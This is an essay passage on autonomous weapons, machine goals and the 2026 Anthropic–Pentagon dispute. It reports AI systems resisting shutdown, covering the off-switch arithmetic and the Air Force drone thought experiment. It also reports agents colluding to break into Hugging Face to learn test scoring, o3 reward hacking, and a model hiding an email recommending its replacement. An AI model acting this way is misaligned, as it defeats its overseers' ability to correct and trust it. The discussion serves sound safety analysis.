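The survey only weakly supports this. People may dislike the idea of killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, in which case better robots would change their minds. Asking the same people about a robot that never made a mistake would help. Conventions can also change as people get used to a weapon. Sparrow admits that his case is weaker than many critics would like, but he considers it strong enough to justify a treaty.

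### The Vatican's position

The Catholic Church accepts that machines are not moral agents and still wants a ban on autonomous weapons. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. It holds that only a human being is truly a moral agent and that people must bear final responsibility for decisions made with AI. Marks could agree with both statements. But the note concludes that autonomous weapons raise grave ethical concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It repeats Francis's statement that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and his call to prohibit the use of these weapons.

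The word "choose" is awkward in a document that denies machines moral agency, and a defender of the tool view could reply that no machine ever chooses. The demand still makes sense if it means that a person should decide about each killing. *Antiqua et Nova* also repeats a warning from AI researchers that autonomous weapons could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity. The warning is consistent with the document's view of machines, since a machine can be very destructive without being a moral agent.

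In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that political and military leaders increasingly avoid responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. Sparrow attributes the gap in responsibility to machines becoming too independent for anyone to control, whereas Leo attributes it to leaders handing over decisions they could have kept. More reliable machines would not solve the problem Leo describes, and they might make it worse by giving leaders a better excuse to delegate.

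## Writers who expect machines to acquire goals of their own

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue aims that destroy them. The American philosopher John Searle disagreed in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 essay in the *New York Review of Books*. He argued that a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives, so it is unrealistic to imagine one setting out on its own to kill everybody.

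Searle thought nobody had given a reason to believe that a computer has real motives. In his view, a real motive would have to exist whatever anyone thought about it, as a toothache does. He thought computation was more like money, which exists only because people accept certain things as money. The circuits in a chess computer change voltage, and people interpret the changes as moves in a game.

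Searle wrote that it was easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human being they recognized. His argument therefore does not rule out misuse or specification failures like that of Wiener's war-game machine.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system of brain, body and surroundings, that mathematics cannot model such a system well enough to reproduce it, and that computers can run only what mathematics can express. On this view, no computer will ever have general intelligence or a will. They assume that a machine must reproduce the human system to match what it does, which is doubtful, because chess programs beat every human player without modelling one. And even if Landgrebe and Smith are right, an armed drone needs only to find people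 and fly at them, which doesn't require general intelligence.

### A missile that behaves as if it wanted something

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Searle's distinction would do little to reassure someone running from a heat-seeking missile. The British statistician I. J. Good had already used the homing missile in 1962 as an example of a machine that behaves as if it had a motive.

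Many homing missiles steer by a simple rule. A seeker in the nose measures how fast the direction to the target is turning, and the autopilot turns the missile in proportion:

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the missile's sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which it closes on the target, *ω* is the rate at which the direction to the target turns, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the missile is on a collision course and flies straight. If the target swerves and the direction turns by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) a second, a missile closing at 600 metres a second with *N* = 4 accelerates sideways at 120 metres per second squared, about twelve times the acceleration of gravity.

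A homing missile's guidance rule doesn't refer to desires, but the missile corrects its course after every swerve, and a pilot will survive longer by treating it as if it were trying to hit him. So machines can be dangerous even if they have no desires.

The missile example does not show that a machine could acquire a new aim. Engineers chose what the missile seeks and how it steers, and the missile cannot change either. It does nothing to protect itself, and if it loses its target, it doesn't adopt another goal. Searle could accept all of this, since he agreed that people design computers to behave as if they had motives. Anyone who expects machines to work against their makers still has to explain where the unwanted aim would come from.

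### Why almost any objective favours staying switched on

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only aim is to play good chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these aims separately, because they all help with chess.

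The reasoning for the off switch has four steps.

1. The system compares possible plans by how well each is likely to achieve its objective.
2. Its picture of the world includes itself, so it can work out that it will win no more games once someone has switched it off.
3. Some of the plans open to it make a switch-off less likely.
4. Those plans score higher than otherwise similar ones, unless they cost too much or the objective counts against them.

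Suppose a system will complete its task with probability *q* if nobody interferes, and someone will switch it off before it finishes with probability *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − *p*)*q*. If it disables the switch, the time and effort this takes lower its chance of success by *c*, from *q* to *q* − *c*. Disabling the switch gives the better chance whenever *c* is smaller than *pq*. With *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.02, the system succeeds 81 per cent of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 88 per cent if it disables the switch.

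The calculation does not depend on the task, so Omohundro expected machines with very different objectives to behave similarly. The same calculation applies to resources, because extra fuel, money or computing power usually raises *q*. A system may also protect its objective from change, since a version with a different objective would do less to achieve the current one. These are all instrumental sub-goals, which Samuel called subsidiary intentions.

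Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. He proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them switch it off. Russell and three colleagues worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

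Suppose a robot is considering a plan that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the robot proposes the plan first, and the owner switches the robot off whenever the plan is bad, the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

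Russell's remedy depends on the owner's judgment. Suppose the robot's plan is good with probability 0.8, and acting at once has an expected value of 4. Deferring to an owner who always judges correctly raises that to 8, but deferring to one who has no time to think and decides at random lowers it to 2, so the robot does better by ignoring the second owner. An operator who supervises a fast weapon may well be in that owner's position, which makes the remedy weakest in the situations where armies most want autonomy.

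Many systems do not satisfy the four steps. A homing missile doesn't compare plans, has no model of itself, and destroys itself to complete its task. Large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, don't calculate the value of every available plan either. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can get most of what they want from AI systems that each perform a limited task and then stop. Omohundro would not consider this a refutation, because he defined his drives as tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. The dispute is therefore about which systems have these drives and how hard they are to counteract.

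A weapon would come closer to Omohundro's robot if it planned its own missions, earned points for destroying targets, and could receive an order to turn back. That order would lower its expected score, so it would have an incentive to avoid receiving it. In a widely repeated story from 2023, a simulated drone attacked its operator for this reason, but no such simulation took place. Designers can remove the incentive by giving the weapon as many points for obeying a recall as for hitting the target. This balance can be hard to get exactly right, because giving more points for obeying would create an incentive to provoke recalls.

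### What these writers want done about weapons

Russell has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2015, mainly because small weapons could kill a great many people at once. Someone who takes Omohundro's argument seriously might be expected to oppose them instead because they could rebel.

Each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so killing 10,000 people with them would take a large organization, whose members may reveal the plan or refuse to take part. But one person could launch as many autonomous drones as he can buy. *Slaughterbots*, the film that Russell helped make and Callender criticized, is about this risk.

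Doubts about machine ability do little to answer this argument. Someone trying to terrorize a city with 10,000 drones could consider the attack a success even if half of them crashed or hit the wrong person, though the same result would be a disaster for an army trying to obey the law. The drones don't need to understand what a civilian is, because the attacker doesn't care whether they hit civilians.

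Two better objections are that nets and other cheap defences might stop many small drones, and that a group planning a massacre will not obey a treaty. Russell replies to the second that a treaty would stop arms manufacturers from mass-producing the weapons, so fewer would reach such groups. The ban on chemical weapons is some evidence for this, though drone parts are much easier to buy than nerve agents, and the software can be copied.

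In "Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons" (2020), Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued that swarms of small weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. He also argued that autonomous weapons could make war between great powers more likely by speeding up escalation. He thought an agreement on autonomous weapons would give governments practice in controlling more powerful AI.

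Practice could also do harm, because states that fail to agree on weapons may conclude that AI treaties don't work. The weakened mandate of November 2026 was not an encouraging precedent. Weapons are also a difficult place to start, because armies already want them and an inspector can't tell what a drone's software allows it to do by looking at the outside. The argument about escalation seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or on any view about machine motives.

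Others who fear superintelligence see weapons as a small part of the danger. Tegmark supports restrictions on them, but writes that a machine with harmful aims would need only an internet connection, not a robot body. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by means people would not foresee. If they are right, a ban on armed drones would do little to prevent such a defeat.

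How much weapons matter to a takeover depends on how capable the machine is. A machine that could design its own weapons and persuade people to build them would gain little from an existing arsenal, but a less capable one might gain a lot, because taking over armed drones is easier than inventing a substitute. People who expect AI to improve gradually therefore have more reason to worry about existing weapons than people who expect a sudden leap.

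Some critics think talk of machines acquiring their own goals draws attention away from what armies are doing now. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* calls Skynet and the Terminator, the rebellious computer and killing machine of the films, "convenient distractions". It reviews *AI, Automation, and War*, for which the sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli defence and technology sectors. King found that armies use AI mostly for decision support, and he thinks both the hopes and the fears about full autonomy are misplaced. The review adds that just enough "human control" survives to deflect responsibility.

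This complaint is fair to press coverage. A public that pictures conscious robots may feel reassured to hear that an officer approves each strike, even if the officer has only seconds to do it. The complaint is less fair to Russell, whose drones have no wishes. Worrying about future machines also doesn't have to distract people from present ones. In 2026, for example, a company that expects AI to become extremely powerful lost its military contracts because of a restriction on how armies could use its current models.

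### General-purpose agents in 2026

Omohundro's argument was largely theoretical in 2008. There is now some evidence from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published its account in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

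Nobody assigned the agents the aim of breaking in, but it apparently served an aim that came from the test, which was to do well. Knowing how examiners award points helps with almost any examination, so the break-in is a good example of an instrumental sub-goal. It is weaker evidence that the agents had any final purpose of their own.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, reported a different case in October. Its *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) describes a model that occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The model's behaviour resembles Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its objective,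 although this model was apparently trying to be loyal.

In both cases the researchers had to infer motives partly from what the models wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable evidence of what produced its behaviour. Still, these observations of real systems make it harder to dismiss instrumental sub-goals as purely theoretical.

These examples are not evidence about weapons in service. The Harpy doesn't read text, exchange messages with other Harpies, plan over many steps or influence later versions of itself. The Hugging Face agents were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what their examiners had asked for. A weapon would raise the same questions only if somebody put a general-purpose model in charge of it. Payne's simulated nuclear crises also concern that possibility, which the American government and one of its suppliers were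 arguing about by early 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By early 2026 they were using it for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, but they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

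The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was discussing a new deployment of Claude and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a clause allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services. One heading in his memorandum read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

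Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most capable AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show every day. He thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

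Amodei makes a modest claim about present models only. He does not mention rebellion, and his argument resembles Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons. In an email to the Pentagon, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. But his public statement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot check how far short the models fell or say when they would be good enough. A model's maker usually knows its faults best, but it also has an interest in avoiding blame for them.

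The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that models such as Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the danger grows when the models act with little or no supervision. This description covers both ordinary mistakes and anything like an emergent goal. A weapons inspector would need to tell the two apart, because more practice at recognizing camouflaged trucks, for example, might correct a mistake but not a divergent goal.

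Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of government contracts. He also mentioned a Cold War law that might let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

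The Pentagon denied that it wanted what Anthropic was forbidding. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved, so the weapon could satisfy Parnell's statement and still break Anthropic's rule.

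The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that did not depend on wanting such weapons. An army can't know all its future needs, and it may not want to ask a supplier's permission during a war. If missiles were approaching a ship faster than its crew could respond, a dispute over whether the contract allowed automatic fire would be absurd. But the parties could have written an exception for that case, as the Pentagon's own directive does for some defensive systems. The demand for all lawful uses went much further, leaving the law as the only limit when states disagreed about what it required.

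*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, used both phrases on social media. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts that allowed all lawful purposes, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would push for the same two limits in talks about classified work. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter supporting Anthropic. If their employers gave in one by one, Anthropic would lose its contracts over the restriction, and the Pentagon could use another model for what Anthropic had prohibited.

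President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and formally made it on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* compares the first ruling from each court.

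| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the designation temporarily |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Found for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

Rita Lin, the judge in California, concluded in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but it backed away from this claim when the evidence showed that the company could not. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free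 to choose another supplier.

Two weeks later Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke at a defence conference in Washington. A former Anthropic engineer had just warned that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Michael calling such fears a "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. He also repeated that the Pentagon needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and said it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

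Michael may be right about the end of the decade and still be wrong about weapons, because Amodei argued for the restriction on the grounds that current models make mistakes. A person can accept that argument and still consider talk of extinction ridiculous. Persuading Michael that superintelligence is dangerous would not show that today's Claude misidentifies trucks.

On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit appeals court wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation overseas, so the Pentagon could not be sure that the model would work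 when needed. Katsas noted that Claude could be set up to identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack, and launch a strike.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which relies on timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the new term. This is a good point, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon did more than switch to another supplier.

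According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the legal definition of a supply chain risk does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The law defines it as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of sabotage better, since saboteurs usually hide what they are doing.

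The two courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin found that the ban on autonomous warfare was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. She traced one set of refusals to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one. Katsas emphasized Anthropic's practice of training Claude on a "constitution", a document of values meant to shape its behavior. Both descriptions can be accurate, since training might stop a model from helping with a strike even though a contract cannot.

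The Pentagon was therefore partly concerned that a machine might not do what its user wanted. The values in question came from Anthropic's training, so the machine hadn't acquired a goal that nobody assigned, but an officer whose weapon fails to fire would have the same problem either way. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those are good reasons to keep a model away from an autonomous weapon, as Anthropic had asked, but poor reasons to prefer a rival's model, because the Pentagon had conceded in California that other models were black boxes too.

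Both courts were deciding whether the government could exclude Anthropic, and neither had to decide whether its model, Claude, was reliable enough to choose targets. The California ruling remained in effect after the Washington one because it concerned a separate designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, while the petition was still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon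 can still buy models from another company that permits every lawful use.

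## How a weapon's instructions go wrong

At least four technical problems could lead a weapon to attack something its makers wanted it to spare. It may mistake one thing for another, meet conditions its makers did not prepare it for, pursue a badly chosen objective, or repeat unwanted behavior it learned in training. A machine can fail in any of these ways without being creative or having goals of its own. Lack of understanding contributes to misidentification and to failures in unfamiliar conditions, but bad objectives and unwanted learned behavior can become more dangerous as machines get better at solving problems.

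### Mistaking civilians for combatants

Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are combatants. It correctly flags 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. That makes 19 combatants and 49 civilians, so 28 per cent of the people it flags are combatants. A weapon that killed everyone the recogniser flagged would kill more than two civilians for each combatant.

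This happens because the town has 49 civilians for every combatant, so a small error rate among civilians produces many errors. If *p* is the fraction of people who are combatants, and the recogniser flags a fraction *s* of the combatants and *f* of the civilians, the share of its flags that are correct is

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

At a front line where half the people are combatants, 95 per cent of the same recogniser's flags would be correct. In a city where 2 people in 1,000 are combatants, less than 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy in all three places.

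For 90 per cent of the flags in the town to be correct, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about 2 of the 980 civilians. A second recogniser with the same error rates could come close to this by checking everyone the first one flagged, if the two made mistakes independently. About 18 combatants and 2 or 3 civilians would then remain flagged. But both recognisers may well mistake the same farmer with a long-handled tool for a combatant.

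The same arithmetic applies to human observers. If a sentry wrongly suspects one civilian in twenty, most of the people he suspects will be civilians too, though he can question them before he shoots. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, a system that helps the US military find targets. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. These figures suggest people still had a useful advantage, but they can't be put into the formula because they don't separate missed targets from false alarms.

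A weapon can misidentify its target without being intelligent, as a mine does when it explodes under a farmer instead of a soldier. Such errors are much less likely with a weapon that homes in on air-defence radars, because few civilian objects give off similar signals.

### Conditions outside the training data

The calculation for the town assumes that the error rates from testing still apply. Distribution shift can make them wrong without warning from the system. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, reports an example from Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program had performed well with a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was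 right about 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident in its answers.

Suppose a weapon may fire only when its recogniser is at least 85 per cent confident. This program would pass that check. A commander who trusted the confidence figure would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 attacks but would get about 75. Many recognisers calculate confidence by comparing how well an image fits each of the categories they were trained to recognise. An unfamiliar object can therefore get a high confidence figure just because one category fits less badly than the others.

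Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic recognition. His figures were rough and came from one experimental program. But the problem is harder to fix for weapons than for cars, because an air force can't photograph Chinese missiles from every angle as easily as a car company can photograph more pedestrians. Developers increasingly make artificial images from real ones, but these images may leave out something important, just as the designers at Thule didn't account for the moon.

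An enemy can also look for conditions that are unfamiliar to the weapon. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an exercise in which eight US Marines tried to get past a system for detecting people, part of a programme called Squad X at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The system detected none of them. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, they worked out how to beat it within a day. Some somersaulted, two moved forward under a cardboard box, and one walked along holding fir branches. Business Insider quotes Scharre's explanation that the system had learned to detect people walking.

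These missed detections could lead to unintended attacks if a weapon used the detector as a safety check. A weapon programmed not to fire near people would still fire if its detector missed a family sheltering under a tarpaulin.

A child who knows what a person is would not lose track of one who got into a box. Engineers could add boxes and somersaults to the training data, and the detector would then probably catch both. But if the sceptics are right that it doesn't understand what a person is, it might still miss Marines who tried something new.

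### Why a high score can be a bad sign

A weapon that recognizes everything correctly can still do harm if its objective is wrong, as with Wiener's war-game machine. Designers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they give the system a score that roughly tracks it. Some options score well only because the score is inaccurate, and a system that searches for the highest score will find these as well as the good ones.

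*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a program that can produce three outputs, each scored as 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature.

| Output | How often the program produces it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

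C is the worst output but has the highest score. The score still looks reliable in everyday use, because it correctly ranks A above B and C rarely appears. If the outputs were plans for an air strike, C might destroy many decoys that the score counts as missile launchers.

The harm depends on how many plans the system produces before choosing one. If it produces one plan at random, the average quality is 0.74. If it produces five and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because it usually finds A and only occasionally C. A tester who tried the system with five plans would therefore have recommended it. But if it produces 100, it finds C 87 per cent of the time, and the average quality drops to 0.47.

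When the score comes from a trained model, strong optimisation also causes a kind of distribution shift. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the scoring model's training data, so the model scores them less reliably.

The decline isn't inevitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is named after the economist's maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It explains that searching harder continues to help if very good options are more common than very large scoring errors, but eventually becomes useless or harmful if the large errors are more common. War seems likely to be the second case, because an enemy has a strong incentive to create large errors.

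This can happen even if the machine has no goal except a high score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that the gap between score and aim is a property of the score, not of the optimiser's intent. The machine doesn't have to be creative either, although a more inventive one would find errors its designers had missed.

### A drone that gains by disobeying

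Suppose a drone that never misses flies 100 training missions in a simulator and earns 10 points for each object it destroys. On 20 of the missions, it targets the wrong object, such as an ambulance, and the operator orders it to abort. The table compares this scoring rule with three attempts to improve it, each making one change to the original rule.

| What the drone does | 10 points per hit | Lose 15 for each ignored abort | Gain 12 for each obeyed abort | Lose 50, instead of gaining 10, for each wrong hit |
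|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every abort | 800 | 800 | 1,040 | 800 |
| Ignores aborts | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 | −200 |
| Fires before the operator can abort | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −200 |
| Aims only at wrong objects, then obeys | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |

Under the original rule, a weapon scores 200 points more for disobeying an abort order than for obeying it, so training would favour disobedience. If ignoring an abort is penalised, the weapon scores higher by firing before the operator has time to object. Rewarding obedience gives it an incentive to threaten ambulances so that it can collect points for leaving them alone when told to.

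The last rule works because it measures what the operator was trying to prevent. The simulator can apply the rule because ambulances are labeled in the simulation. In a real battle, the drone and its operator may fail to identify them. And if the designers forgot to put ambulances in the simulator, the rule would never penalize anything.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in a simulated warehouse, where an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. On the direct route, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone switches the agent off to avoid a collision. It is then stuck and keeps losing points until the episode ends, which can take 100 steps in total. A longer route passes a button that disables the switch. If the direct route took 8 steps and the longer one 14, the agent would average −29 points on the direct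 route and 36 if it disabled the switch.

Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what they really wanted. They ran two learning programs on several such tests. The programs did well on the visible score but poorly on the hidden one. The researchers had expected this because neither program had any mechanism for handling a difference between the two scores.

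An agent can learn to keep its operator from stopping it without knowing that the operator has a stop button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent trying actions at random might lock a door or disable its operator, find that the trial then lasts longer and earns more reward, and learn to repeat the action.

The best-known example involving a weapon never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that hunted anti-aircraft missiles. A human operator gave the final permission for each strike. In the version DroneXL (2023) published before the correction, Hamilton says that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator who sometimes stopped it. He says that after its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the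 communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

An Air Force spokeswoman denied that any such simulation had taken place. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton then told the conference's organizers that he "misspoke" about a "thought experiment". He added that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that the thought experiment came from outside the military.

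Hamilton was right about the incentive, and destroying the tower in his story works much like firing early in the table. But a drone that learns by trial and error could learn to destroy the tower only if its simulator included an operator, made the tower destructible, and stopped the aborts once the tower was gone. Programmers teaching a drone to hunt missiles would have little reason to include all this. The story is more plausible for a drone controlled by a general-purpose model, which might work out the tower's importance from a description of its situation, without practice.

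### Habits learned in training

Systems can also keep unwanted behavior after the scoring stops. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, even though the boat crashed into things and caught fire. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

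That program had no concept of a race. Later models can usually identify what people want from them, which makes it more surprising when they do something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test that asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. Instead, the model wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. It also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

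METR found such cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, perhaps because the model could see the scoring code. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. The model also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts at a task that supposedly helped scientists with real-world research, though METR acknowledged the scenario was somewhat contrived. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, although testers were paid for high scores.

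The model received no reward during these tests. According to METR, it learned to cheat during training, when high scores did bring a reward, and carried the habit over. A weapon could likewise behave on the battlefield in ways that earned it points in the simulator, even though it no longer earns any.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found more direct evidence that training matters. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model had been trained to reason by reinforcement learning and the other was its earlier version. The reasoning-trained models exploited their instructions 32 to 170 per cent more often. Exploits also occurred outside programming. A model short of its sales quota might record an invalid sale, and an email assistant might hide a message recommending that it be replaced.

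The increase with newer models is not steady. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined successful attempts at programming tasks for evidence that the model had deliberately exploited the test. The most common exploit was to look up the finished solution in the project's stored history. The table shows the share of compared tasks in which at least one successful attempt involved a confirmed exploit.

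| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

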